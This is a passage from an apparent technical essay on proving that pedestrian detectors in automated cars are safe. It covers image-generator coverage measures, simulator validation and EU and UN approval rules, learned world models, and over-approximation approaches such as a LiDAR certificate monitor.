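Large balls can also inflate coverage. If we remove the wheelchair user at 11 from the example, the nearest real neighbour of the one at 10 is the adult at 3. Her ball then has a radius of 7 and includes the generated adult at 3.3. Coverage rises from 60% to 100%, although the generator hasn't changed. With $k=5$, this can happen to any kind of road user with five or fewer images in the real set, because at least one of the five nearest neighbours must then show something else.

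*CADMA* (2026) proposes a newer measure that caps each radius at the average radius over all real images. In the example, this shrinks her ball to the range from 7.5 to 12.5, and she counts as uncovered again. But capping the radius doesn't help if she is missing from the real set.

Choosing the reference data therefore means deciding again what counts as a pedestrian image. The people who collect the real images decide what the generator has to cover, and the well-known driving datasets contain very few children or wheelchair users.

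### Which images count as close

Researchers also have to choose how to measure the distance between two images. Comparing pixels works badly, because shifting a picture by one pixel can change a large share of the values without changing what a person sees. Researchers therefore pass each image through a neural network trained for another task, often classifying photographs, and compare the lists of numbers, called features, that the network computes along the way.

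Measured coverage can depend heavily on which network supplies the features. Naeem and colleagues evaluated generated recordings of spoken digits, converted to images of the sound. Coverage was 2% with features from a photograph classifier and 65% with features from an untrained network with random weights. They consider the 2% a severe underestimate because the recordings include a variety of digits, which they know from listening rather than from either score.

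Nishankar and colleagues tested how well different features separate real brain scans from generated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features from two networks trained on general images scored 0.56 and 0.58, while those from a network trained on radiology images scored 0.82. Measuring a driving generator's coverage could have the same problem. If the features barely distinguish wheelchair users from cyclists, generated cyclists will count as covering wheelchair users. The features implicitly determine which pedestrians count as alike, and the network learned them from data collected for another purpose.

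Feature distances are also awkward to combine with a proof, because the two steps that extend the proof from generated to real images must use the same distance. The verifier would therefore also have to process the feature network, which is usually far larger than the networks in the taxiing and braking proofs.

### Searching for the closest generated image

For their taxiing aircraft, Katz and colleagues used a recall measure that needs neither features nor neighbours. Each training image $o_i$ comes with a known position and heading $s_i$. They computed how close the generator can get to it:

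$$r_i = \min_{z \in Z}\ \lVert g(s_i, z) - o_i\rVert_2$$

Recall is the share of training images for which $r_i$ is at most a limit $r_{\max}$. The distance compares pixels, which is easier to justify for 8×16 images of one runway than for street scenes.

The same kind of optimisation used in the safety proof finds the minimum by searching all latent values instead of a sample. The match must also have the right position and heading, whereas standard recall and coverage ignore labels. The measure therefore tests the first half of the bridge directly, one image at a time, with $r_{\max}$ as the allowed distance $\delta$.

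Katz and colleagues compared the generator from their proof with the one that had lost the dashes of the centreline. The generator from the proof had smaller and more tightly clustered distances. Its worst match had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle, while the other generator's worst match was missing large parts of a dash. So the measure detected a serious omission, although people could already see it in the pictures.

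It is less clear what distance would be good enough. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning a single pixel from white to black. The same distance spread evenly over all 128 pixels changes each by about 9% of the brightness range. Katz and colleagues don't choose a value for $r_{\max}$. They use the measure to compare generators.

The safety proof holds only for images that the generator can produce exactly, so it doesn't cover a training image that differs even slightly from all of them. The group thinks it unlikely that any training image matches exactly. The controller probably steers much the same for a nearly identical image, but nobody has proved that it does. The group left proofs that also cover generated images with added pixel noise to future work.

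The measure also uses the generator's training images, so a generator that had merely memorised them would score perfectly. Testing on images held back from training would be fairer.

### Sanity checks for the measures

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six measures of realism and six of diversity on artificial data for which they could say in advance how a sound measure should behave. They applied 30 pass-or-fail criteria to each measure. The diversity measures failed between 17 (coverage) and 21 (recall) of these, and the realism measures failed between 12 (density) and 20.

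The table shows how the two main diversity measures did on some of the checks.

| Check | Expected behaviour | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated data lose nine of ten clusters, one at a time | score falls | pass | pass |
| Generated data thin out in nine of ten clusters at once | score falls | fail | pass |
| One outlier joins the data | score hardly reacts | fail | pass |
| Real and generated data differ completely in one dimension and match in many others | score is low | fail | fail |
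| Real and generated data fill two cubes that overlap by 20% | score is near 0.2 | fail | fail |
| Both sets grow beyond 1,000 points | score settles | fail | fail |

All 12 measures failed the last three checks. The failure on the check where only one dimension differs is the most worrying for rare road users, because a wheelchair may affect only a few of the hundreds of features that describe a street scene. Räisä and colleagues suspect that when a single distance combines all the dimensions, the others hide such a difference.

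They conclude that none of the measures can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another one. This is a serious problem for verification, because engineers who want to rely on a proof need to know whether the generator covers enough. Knowing that it covers more than another one doesn't help them much.

Some of the failures deserve less weight, because one check involves rounding numbers, which matters more for spreadsheets than for photographs, and some pass marks are narrow. Räisä and colleagues reply that one would have to dismiss a great many checks before any measure passed nearly all the rest, but they accept that an imperfect measure can still be useful.

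### A missing class of trucks

In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) set out to build a measure whose value is meaningful on its own. Ordinary coverage counts a ball as fully covered if it contains a single generated image, and one image can lie in many balls. If the generator in the earlier example had drawn one adult at 2 and four distant smears, coverage would still be 60%, because the point at 2 lies within or on the edge of all three adults' balls.

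Their Clipped Coverage gives full credit only if a ball contains at least $k$ generated images, as many as it has real neighbours:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\!\left(\frac{\#\{j:\ \lVert x_i - y_j\rVert \le r_k(x_i)\}}{k},\ 1\right)$$

A correction then rescales the result so that a set containing a fraction $x$ of real images, with the rest noise, scores $x$. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best generators scored about 0.4, roughly the same score as a set of 40% real images and 60% noise.

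*CADMA* solves the same problem by letting each generated image count for only one real image, which lowers the score in the example from 60% to 20%. In four tests with known answers, the average error was 0.21 for both recall and coverage, 0.035 for Clipped Coverage and 0.027 for the new measure. But when Salvy and colleagues ran their measure through the checks of Räisä and colleagues, it failed 16 of the 30 criteria, one fewer than coverage. They dispute a few of these failures, including one where a score of 0.947 missed a pass mark of 0.95.

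They also tested whether Clipped Coverage reacts when the generated set lacks a rare class. The real set and the stand-in for the generated set each held 20,000 real photographs from eight CIFAR-10 classes. They then added up to 2,500 trucks to the real set only, and the score fell as the number of trucks grew. The paper reports a reaction when trucks made up 0.00125% of the real set, but that would be a quarter of one photograph. The image counts suggest that the paper's percentages are a hundred times too low, which would make the smallest detected share about 0.125%, or 25 trucks.

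That is still quite sensitive, but the test was favourable because only the trucks were missing. With a real generator, a class that makes up 0.1% of the images can change the score by only a few thousandths. In another test, with 50,000 photographs per set, the standard deviation of the score across random subsets was up to 0.008. A generator that scores 0.4 is also missing so much else that nobody could tell from the total score whether it draws trucks.

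A list of the uncovered images is more useful than the score. *CADMA* produced such a list for a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, which included old-style aircraft and roosters. Someone had to look through the images to identify these categories, but did not have to name them beforehand. For a generator of driving scenes, such a list could reveal that wheelchairs are missing, provided that the real set contains several and the features distinguish them.

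Both newer measures also penalise a generator for producing some images too rarely. That penalty is appropriate when engineers test with random samples, but a proof over all latent values only requires that the generator can produce those images.

### Counting tests by category

Engineers can measure coverage without features by listing the situations they want to test and counting how many occur. This is harder with an interactive world model, a generator in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car under test. The same request can lead to different events, and some events that look dangerous are faults of the generator.

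Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore keep separate accounts of what the tester requested, what happened and what counts as evidence. Let $\Omega_{\text{req}}$ be the set of requested categories, $\Omega_{\text{real}}$ the categories that occurred in at least one run, and $\Omega_{\text{valid}}$ those that occurred in at least one run that counts. Then

$$C_{\text{real}} = \frac{|\Omega_{\text{real}} \cap \Omega_{\text{req}}|}{|\Omega_{\text{req}}|} \qquad\qquad C_{\text{valid}} = \frac{|\Omega_{\text{valid}} \cap \Omega_{\text{req}}|}{|\Omega_{\text{req}}|}$$

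If a tester requests ten categories and eight occur, but two of the eight occur only in faulty runs, coverage is 80% across all runs and 60% across valid runs. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night does not count as covered if the generator produces a daytime scene with only vehicles. An emergency stop caused by a disconnected road on the simulator's map does not count either. Repeats of the same failure count once toward variety.

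The group applied these rules to 1,219 events from the traffic simulator TeraSim, nearly all of which looked dangerous. They classed 690, or 57%, as artefacts of the simulation, 230 as valid failures of the driving system and 299 as valid dangerous situations. They then compared ways of choosing 100 of these events. The coverage score in the table is based on both single categories and pairs of categories.

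| Selection rule | Coverage score | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 9% | 100 | 0 |
| Most categories | 24% | 17 | 58 |
| WM-Cov | 23% | 99 | 0 |

Choosing events only for the number of categories they cover fills more than half the selection with artefacts. The WM-Cov rule avoids them largely because it subtracts points for anything marked as a likely artefact, so the result depends on those marks being right. Two sets of labels for 141 events agreed exactly on only 41% of them, and agreement beyond chance was 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were about duplicates, but the labels for artefacts matched completely.

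Cui and colleagues also made 360 requests to DriveArena, a platform that generates camera images while a driving system reacts to them. They used two driving systems, six descriptions of the conditions, and runs of 5 and 7.5 seconds. Of the requests, 304 led to complete runs and 56 to partial ones. One driving system completed all 90 of its 5-second runs, while the other completed only 58 of its 90 7.5-second runs. The group does not treat these numbers as evidence of visual realism, and a complete run does not establish that the requested fog or cyclists were recognisable in the images.

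Under the proposed rule, testing stops when new runs add hardly any valid categories or new types of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, and no required category is empty. The rule is only as good as the list of required categories, and somebody has to write that list, which brings back the problem of the missing definition. The TeraSim data divide collisions into those with vehicles (90) and those with pedestrians (140), so one adult on foot is enough to fill the pedestrian category. If nobody has listed wheelchair users, testing can stop even if no run includes a wheelchair user.

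### What a high score establishes

A high coverage score means that most images in one real set have a generated image nearby, for one choice of features and one $k$. If the set is a random sample of what the car's camera will record, engineers can infer, within a statistical margin, that the same holds for most future images. But the remaining images could easily include all those that show a rare kind of road user. With $k=5$, a perfect generator would score 96.9% on average, and one that left out a kind of road user seen in one image in a thousand would score 96.8%.

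To extend a proof to the covered images, engineers would still have to assume that the neighbouring generated image has the right label and that the detector answers correctly on both. The taxiing study removes the assumption about labels, because its search holds the position and heading fixed. It measures how far each of 10,000 simulator images is from the nearest image in the proof, but does not prove that the controller still steers safely when the images differ by that much.

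## Validating the simulator and where the chain of evidence ends

A coverage score compares a generator's images with one set of recordings. Before anyone uses a simulator's results as evidence about real cars, somebody has to decide that the simulator represents the road well enough for that use. Engineers split this job into model verification, validation and accreditation.

### Correct code, wrong fog

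Robert Sargent's widely used guide, *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (2013), describes verification as ensuring that the computer program and its implementation are correct, and validation as showing that the model is accurate enough for its intended application. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, makes the same distinction. It defines verification as comparing a simulator with its own specifications, and validation as comparing it with the real world, with the intended use in mind. The US Department of Defense adds accreditation, the official decision to certify a model as acceptable for a specific purpose, for which somebody has to take responsibility.

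A simulator can pass the first check and fail the second. Suppose it draws fog with a standard equation from the 1920s:

$$L(d) = L_0\,e^{-\beta d} + L_{\text{fog}}\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta d}\big)$$

Here $L_0$ is the brightness of a pedestrian's coat seen up close, $L(d)$ its apparent brightness at distance $d$, $L_{\text{fog}}$ the brightness of the fog itself, and $\beta$ the density of the fog. With $\beta = 0.06$ per metre, the contrast between coat and fog at 30 metres is $e^{-1.8}$, or about 17%, of its value up close. Engineers compare the simulator's output with this formula and find only rounding errors, so the simulator passes verification.

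Then they compare the simulator with a real camera at night. Its fog equation assumes that daylight illuminates the fog evenly. At night, much of the light comes from the car's own headlamps, and the fog scatters some of it back into the camera as a bright veil. The simulator doesn't reproduce this veil, so it fails validation for night driving, although the code contains no mistake. It may still pass for daytime driving.

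Verifying a simulator's code does not ensure realistic output, because code that correctly implements an inaccurate model of fog will render fog wrongly every time. The European Commission's regulation nevertheless describes verification as assurance that a simulator will not behave unrealistically for inputs that nobody can test.

Engineers can verify little about a learned generator. They can confirm that the software computes the network's sums correctly, but no specification describes what the network should generate when they request a pedestrian, so they have to rely almost entirely on validation.

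### What the reference data rest on

Engineers validate a simulator by comparing it with recordings, so they have to trust the recordings. Take a photograph whose label puts a pedestrian twelve metres from the car. The distance might come from a LiDAR scanner, which times a pulse of light:

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ the time the pulse takes to return. This is also a model, though a very good one, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves the pedestrian by 15 centimetres. To match the scan to the photograph, engineers need to know how the scanner sits relative to the camera, which they work out with a model of the lens. The word "pedestrian" comes from an annotator following a convention, such as the Cityscapes rule that makes wheelchair users "riders".

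The chain of evidence ends in different places for a distance measurement and for a label such as "pedestrian". Laboratories can compare a distance sensor with a more accurate instrument, and that instrument with a still more accurate one, knowing the uncertainty at each step, until they reach the definition of the metre. There is no such standard for "pedestrian", so the chain ends with people agreeing about what they see. That works for most photographs, but it doesn't help with photographs that haven't been taken.

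The reference may also be partly simulated. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real driving tests. They note that a real car can drive among virtual road users, or real vehicle hardware can process simulated sensor data. The first kind of test provides good evidence about the brakes but little about whether a camera would have detected a real person. Of the studies reviewed, 94% report some form of validation or measurement, but only 61 studies combine more than one kind of measure, such as sensor data and vehicle behaviour, and even those do not establish which differences change the result of a test.

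*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can show a model of a natural system to be true. Such systems are open, so the model's results depend on conditions that are only partly known, and the measurements used to test it depend on assumptions too. A match between model and measurement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel each other out.

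A simulator's errors can cancel each other out. If it makes headlamps too bright and pedestrians' coats too dark, a detector might find the same share of pedestrians on a simulated dark road as on a test track. That agreement would disappear if the carmaker fitted different headlamps. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can still confirm a model to a degree, and that more matches, and more varied ones, justify more confidence.

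The sociologist Harry Collins described a tighter circle in *Changing Order* (1985). From 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. Physicists had to know the right result to tell whether a detector worked, but they needed a working detector to find that result. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. He argued that physicists could not escape it by experiment alone, and that the dispute ended partly for social reasons.

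The philosopher Allan Franklin (1994) disagreed with Collins in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*. Physicists had calibrated their detectors with artificial pulses, and Franklin thought this and other checks gave them good reasons to reject Weber's results. Collins held that calibration works only if the artificial pulse resembles the real signal, which was part of the dispute. Testing a car with a dummy pedestrian has the same weakness. The test shows that the car stops for dummies, but testers have to assume that a person would look similar enough to the camera.

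Weber's critics were in a worse position than carmakers, though, because nobody had an independent way to recognise a gravitational wave. People can recognise a pedestrian without a simulator or a detector, so engineers can avoid the circularity for any photograph they have, but not for kinds of pedestrian that appear in none of their recordings.

Axel Gelfert (2012), in *Scientific Models, Simulation, and the Experimenter's Regress*, asked whether computer simulations have their own version of the experimenter's regress and concluded that they are not especially prone to one. Modellers can check whether a result holds when they change the model or the method. When simulating pedestrians, this check helps only if the models don't share the same omissions. Two simulators that both lack wheelchairs can agree on a result that is wrong for wheelchair users. Disagreement is more informative because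 it shows that at least one simulator is wrong.

### Adequate for which purpose?

Most modellers would answer that a model only has to be good enough for the job. Wendy Parker (2020) defends a version of this view in *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View*, arguing that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose rather than how closely it resembles reality overall. The fog equation, for example, may be adequate for estimating how far a camera can see by day, even if it works poorly at night.

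This works well for modest purposes. If engineers use a simulator to look for faults, it is adequate as long as a useful share of those faults also occur with a real camera, which they can check by repeating some of the failures on a track. For this purpose, it hardly matters if the simulator omits many kinds of pedestrian. If they use it to calculate stopping distances, they can check the results against measurements from a real car.

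Proving that a detector finds all pedestrians is much harder, because the simulator would need a match for every real pedestrian image, and nobody can prove that it has one. Stating the simulator's purpose lets engineers ignore some errors, such as those in details that never affect the detector's answer, but they would still face the hardest part, which is showing that no pedestrian images are missing.

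Narrower operating conditions reduce the problem but don't remove it. A car that drives itself only in car parks doesn't have to detect pedestrians on a motorway, but it still has to detect people in wheelchairs or floor-length coats.

Regulators have in effect tested purposes other than the ones they state. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. It requires them to avoid all collisions with road users in their path, which is as universal as "detect all pedestrians". But the test uses a "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers put this object around the stationary car and then in the car's path, for example behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the car has to stop.

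A simulator could well be adequate for that test, because an object of known size and shape can be specified in a drawing, as a runway can. But the definition is partly circular because it starts from what the system can detect. The smallest object is therefore larger for a weaker system, and only the approval authority can challenge that size on the grounds that a toddler is smaller. Pedestrians also differ in more than size, so a small dummy in a bright jacket may be easier to detect than a tall man in black.

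The 2022 regulation likewise prescribes physical tests with a pedestrian target that stands still, crosses the lane at 5 km/h, walks along it or swerves within it. Its general safety standard requires that the overall risk to occupants and other road users be no higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Simulators are more promising for assessing this standard, since it concerns rates and not every single case.

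However, an average can hide a large risk to a small group. Suppose one pedestrian encounter in a thousand involves a wheelchair user, and the system is ten times as dangerous as a human driver to wheelchair users but equally safe for everyone else. If the encounters are otherwise alike, the overall risk rises by only 0.9%. If the system were 1% safer for everyone else, its overall risk would be lower than the human driver's. Whether authorities would accept such a system depends on how finely they divide up "comparable situations".

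### When the simulator is itself learned

Simulation traditionally tests an untrusted driving system in a trusted simulator. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that a driving world model inverts this relationship. The world model is also a neural network, and nobody has established that its virtual road reacts as a real one would. If the driving system hits a generated pedestrian, either the driving system or the world model could be at fault.

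Part of the problem is the training data. A world model learns the probability $p(o' \mid o, a)$ of the next image $o'$, given the current image $o$ and an action $a$ such as braking. It learns this from recorded drives, so it is reliable only for combinations of image and action that occur in them. Drivers hardly ever accelerate towards someone standing in the road, so the recordings contain almost no examples of this. A faulty driving system might do it, and the test would then depend on images that the model generated with almost no relevant data.

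Oefinger and colleagues call the gap between a world model and reality "immeasurable" because the model generates futures that nobody has recorded. That seems too strong, since a traditional simulator also depicts events that never happened, and engineers can compare a world model with reality wherever they have recordings. The better argument is that a world model offers few separate parts to test, whereas engineers can validate a traditional simulator's lens, tyres and brakes separately and rely on physics to combine them.

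Generative models also rarely provide a record of what they have drawn. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 papers that present world models and found that only six offer a way to look up object states or physical parameters while the model runs. With the rest, a tester has to estimate a generated pedestrian's position from the pixels, using another perception system that also needs validating.

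The proofs about taxiing and braking avoid some of these difficulties because their generators only render the view and do not affect how the vehicle responds to the controller.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that a world model should reach before its test results count as evidence. Each level requires all the ones below it.

| Level | What the tester may claim | Evidence required |
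|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks plausible | Scores for image quality and smoothness over time |
| L1 | The virtual world responds to the car's actions | Different commands lead to correspondingly different videos |
| L2 | The responses are valid under declared conditions and for a declared time | Declared training conditions, limited drift, a check that refuses unfamiliar inputs |
| L3 | Testers can tell the simulator's failures from the driving system's | Known signs of failure outside the conditions and a procedure for assigning the cause |
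| L4 | Doing well in simulation predicts doing well on the road | A measured correlation between simulated and real results |

Results from a model at L0 or L1 do not support any claim about a real car. The group tried the lower levels on two openly available models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They used 400 clips from the nuScenes driving dataset, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres such as turning or stopping. Each model received a commanded path and generated a video of the car following it. A separate network estimated the car's motion from the video.

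| Measure | Level | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from real videos (lower is better) | L0 | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same, with more weight on motion (lower is better) | L0 | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Difference from real driving paths (lower is better) | L0 | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Car carries out the commanded manoeuvre | L1 | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | L1 | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
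| Car ends up within 3 m of the commanded position | L1 | 8% | 28% |
| Longest time with an average error of at most 1.8 m | part of L2 | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produces better-looking video than Epona but follows commands less well, so anyone who chose a test environment by image quality would pick the model that responds less accurately to the car. The reversal is only partial, because Epona also does slightly better on one of the L0 measures and the gap on the first measure is small. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that testing two models can show that this can happen, but not how often. They also scored Vista on videos that others had published but generated Epona's themselves, so the comparison is not quite like for like.

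Both models beat the 12.5% expected from guessing the manoeuvre, which is enough for L1. But both are poor at starting and stopping, and a car has to stop for pedestrians. The group suspects that vague boundaries between the manoeuvre categories explain some of this.

The time limits are short as well. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h needs 2.6 seconds to cross a lane 3.6 metres wide. Vista's limit is shorter than that, and Epona's is just long enough. In Tempe, 5.6 seconds passed between the first detection and the impact. The tolerance is also generous, because a car 1.8 metres off to one side has half its body in the next lane.

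The limits show only how long the generated car follows its command. The group did not compare the models with measured physical behaviour or build a check for unfamiliar inputs, so neither model reaches L2.

The network used to estimate the car's movements in this experiment also needs validating. On real videos, its estimates were off by 0.77 metres on average. Nobody has shown that it is equally accurate on generated videos, where blurred or warped scenery might make its estimates worse. The group reproduced Vista's published score using the same network, which confirms their procedure but not the network's accuracy on generated videos.

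The upper levels run into familiar difficulties with rare pedestrians. At L2, a check has to reject inputs outside the training conditions, so it has to detect that a wheelchair user falls outside them even though the world model may draw her as a cyclist. Oefinger and colleagues say that no general procedure for reliable detection exists yet. L3 needs data on real failures, which are scarce.

L4 requires a correlation, but a simulator can achieve a perfect correlation and still greatly underestimate failure rates. If three driving systems fail in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs and in 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones, the simulator ranks them correctly but underestimates their failure rates by a factor of ten. The correlation also covers only situations where someone has collected real results.

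The ladder is a proposal, and the group says it has not yet shown that the levels are sufficient or in the right order. The most useful feature is probably the refusal at L2, where the simulator gives no verdict on an unfamiliar scene, so engineers at least know that they have no evidence about it.

### Who decides that the evidence is enough

In the EU, carmakers can use simulation to support the approval of an automated vehicle if they show that the simulator is credible. Under the 2022 European Commission regulation, they must write a "simulation handbook". It covers the simulator's assumptions and known limits, the origin of the data, the qualifications of the staff, the results of verification and validation, and the remaining uncertainty. The assessment then defines the conditions under which the simulator may be used to support the approval. The March 2026 amendment did not change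 these rules.

The manufacturer makes most of the judgements. It chooses the measures for comparing simulation and reality, and must justify why the remaining difference is acceptable for the purpose of the test. The type-approval authority, the public body that approves vehicle types, assesses the documents and may choose to carry out physical tests of the complete simulator. It is not allowed to replace the manufacturer's judgement of the staff's expertise with its own.

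Some of the required checks would probably miss a type of pedestrian that the simulator omits. In a sensitivity analysis, for example, engineers vary the simulator's parameters to see which ones affect the results most, but a simulator without wheelchairs has no wheelchair parameter to vary. The regulation also requires enough validation scenarios to show that the simulator "will perform in the same manner" in other scenarios. It gives no method for establishing this from a finite sample.

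Rules planned for many more countries will require manufacturers to ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, as UN News (2026) reported in June. The draft, UN Regulation No. 185, reached the Secretary-General on 28 July 2026. According to the United Nations (2026) notice, it counts as adopted after a six-month period for objections, so it was not yet in force at the beginning of December. Countries under a separate treaty, including the United States, have a parallel text. Each of them decides whether to adopt all or part of it, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

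The UN regulation explicitly requires coverage. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, quotes the main passages in its post *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Manufacturers have to explain the methods, measures and targets they used to determine "reasonable" coverage of the operating conditions. Assessors judge whether the simulated, track and road tests together are sufficient. The quoted passages don't give a figure for "reasonable". Coverage also refers to driving situations, not camera images, so a manufacturer could cover "pedestrian crosses at night" without varying the pedestrian.

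Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests. A proposed explanation of the rules, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, would let them run these tests in simulation, within the scope of the toolchain in use. If that toolchain is the manufacturer's own simulator, the tests have the same omissions as the evidence they are meant to check.

Officials are still working out what such an assessor needs to know. In May 2026, a workshop discussed virtual testing in UN vehicle rules more generally. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* lists credibility levels, safety margins and auditors' skills among the points the participants still had to agree on.

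When an authority accepts a simulator, it accepts that the simulator matched measurements in the validation scenarios to within a tolerance that the manufacturer proposed. For pedestrians not covered by those scenarios, the approval rests on the unproved assumption that the simulator does equally well. The EU rules allow for the possibility that it doesn't by requiring manufacturers to report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios every year, and within a month if they had to change the system to deal with a significant risk. Manufacturers might therefore first discover a kind of pedestrian missing from both the simulator and the validation data when their system meets one on a public road.

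## Conservative input models

Defenders of input models reply that the model should include too much rather than too little, an approach that doesn't depend on having recorded every kind of pedestrian.

### Proving more than necessary

Let $R$ again be the set of real images that contain a pedestrian, and let $O$ be an over-approximation of it. Suppose a verifier proves that a network $f$ reports a pedestrian for every image in $O$. Then

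$$R \subseteq O\ \text{ and }\ \forall x \in O:\ f(x)\ \text{reports a pedestrian}\ \Rightarrow\ \forall x \in R:\ f(x)\ \text{reports a pedestrian}$$

The verifier works only with $O$, so only $O$ needs a mathematical definition. To justify the condition $R \subseteq O$, engineers need a property that every pedestrian image has, even if other images have it too. This is a much weaker requirement than a definition, which would have to include every pedestrian image and exclude all others.

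The condition is certain to hold if $O$ is the set of all possible pixel grids, because that set contains $R$ whatever pedestrians look like. But then the only network that passes is one that reports a pedestrian in every image. It is hard to find a set that contains all of $R$ and is still small enough for a useful network to pass.

Because $R$ has no mathematical definition, somebody has to argue from physics, measurement or judgement that it lies inside a smaller set. There are good physical reasons to believe some things about every pedestrian, for example that she takes up space, and these partly answer Hatfield-Dodds's charge that the problem only moves.

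The extra images in $O$ can cause problems beyond false alarms during verification. If they include real images without a pedestrian, a network that passes verification must report a pedestrian in those too, and the car will brake when no pedestrian is there.

### Open values and pixel margins

A simple way to build an over-approximation is to replace each unknown value with a range. In the daytime fog equation, for example, engineers could let the density be anything from 0 to 0.06 per metre. A coat 30 metres away then has between 17% and 100% of its close-up contrast, and a proof over the whole range holds for every fog up to that density.

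The model still doesn't cover the bright veil that headlamps cause at night, because its equation has no term for it. Engineers could add an unknown amount of brightness between zero and some maximum, but only if they know that the veil exists and how bright it can get. A range can express uncertainty about the size of a quantity, but it doesn't help if nobody thought of the quantity. Seshia and colleagues suspect that it may be impossible even to define all the variables for a car in city traffic.

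A margin of pixel noise looks more promising, because it could cover variation that nobody has named. Around every generated image, engineers include all images that differ by at most $\delta$ at each pixel:

$$O_\delta = \{x' :\ \lVert x' - g(s)\rVert_\infty \le \delta\ \text{ for some } s \in S\}$$

The margin cannot be very large, as with the woman in a dark coat at night, because images of the empty street need a margin too. The two margins must not overlap, so every pedestrian must change at least one pixel by more than $2\delta$.

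Suppose a simulator never draws wheelchairs, and a real wheelchair has dark tyres (brightness 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) in front of a grey road (0.5). To cover those pixels, the margin $\delta$ must be at least 0.4. Every pedestrian would then have to change some pixel by more than 0.8, which is close to the difference between black and white. A margin can therefore cover camera noise or slightly wrong shading, but not a wheelchair that the simulator never draws.

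Noise bounds are easier to justify for a laser scanner. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) multiplies each true distance by an unknown factor between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the scanner's known error bound. One scanner mentioned in the paper is accurate to within 2 centimetres. Engineers can test that figure on a bench, whereas a pixel margin has to allow for all of the generator's errors.

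### Anything in the path

The third approach gives up the concept of a pedestrian. If a car avoids every object in its path, it also avoids every person in its path. Bansal and colleagues give a formal reason why this requires no classification. Let $B_1, \dots, B_M$ be the areas of road that $M$ obstacles occupy, and $p$ the car's position. Then

$$\prod_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[p \notin B_i] = \mathbf{1}[p \notin B_1 \cup \dots \cup B_M]$$

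where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The left side checks the obstacles one at a time, while the right side uses only the total occupied area. A car that stays out of that area hits nobody, even if it can't tell which part of it is a person. Classification still helps the car predict movements and plan its route.

The difference matters in cases like the Tempe crash, where the software kept changing its classification of the woman. Bansal and colleagues list three other fatal crashes with published investigations, in which cars failed to detect a truck, a white trailer and a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a barrier).

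The inputs are now laser scans instead of photographs. $R$ is the set of scans taken with a person in the car's path, and $O$ is the set taken with anything above a certain size in the path. $O$ contains $R$ if everyone in the path is above that size.

### A certificate made of laser points

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built on this idea, using LiDAR. If a laser pulse returns from a wall 100 metres away, nothing solid stands on the line between the scanner and that point on the wall. Enough such lines across the lane leave no room for a large obstacle.

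The car runs two programs. The main controller can be as complicated as its designers like and can include neural networks. It selects laser readings that show the road is clear and sends them to a small monitor as a "certificate". If the certificate fails the monitor's checks, the monitor blocks the controller's command and can apply the brakes. In the full design, the scanner signs each reading cryptographically, so the controller can leave readings out but can't invent them. The monitor checks three properties:

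- **Distance:** every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
- **Spread:** the points reach from one edge of the lane to the other, and from the bottom to the top of the space the car needs.
- **Density:** neighbouring points in a row, and neighbouring rows, are no further apart than fixed limits.

If the controller includes a point on a nearby obstacle in the certificate, the certificate fails the distance check. If it leaves out all of the obstacle's points, the certificate has a hole and fails the density check.

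The proof uses a lemma about points $x_0, \dots, x_{n-1}$ on a line. If $x_0$ is within $\delta$ of the left edge, $x_{n-1}$ is within $\delta$ of the right edge, and each point is within $\delta$ of the next, then every segment longer than $\delta$ between the edges contains at least one point. Jackson and colleagues conclude from this that an accepted certificate rules out any obstacle within the stopping distance that is both wider than the limit on horizontal gaps and taller than a similar limit on vertical gaps. They proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out the checks correctly, and used a solver to confirm the lemma for up to about 100 points.

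The stated height limit appears to be slightly too small. Points may deviate from their row's nominal height by up to a permitted amount. If the points in one row are as high as permitted and those in the row below are as low as permitted, the gap between them grows by twice that amount, but the limit includes it only once. The solver could not have detected this problem because it checked only the one-dimensional lemma. A larger limit would fix the problem.

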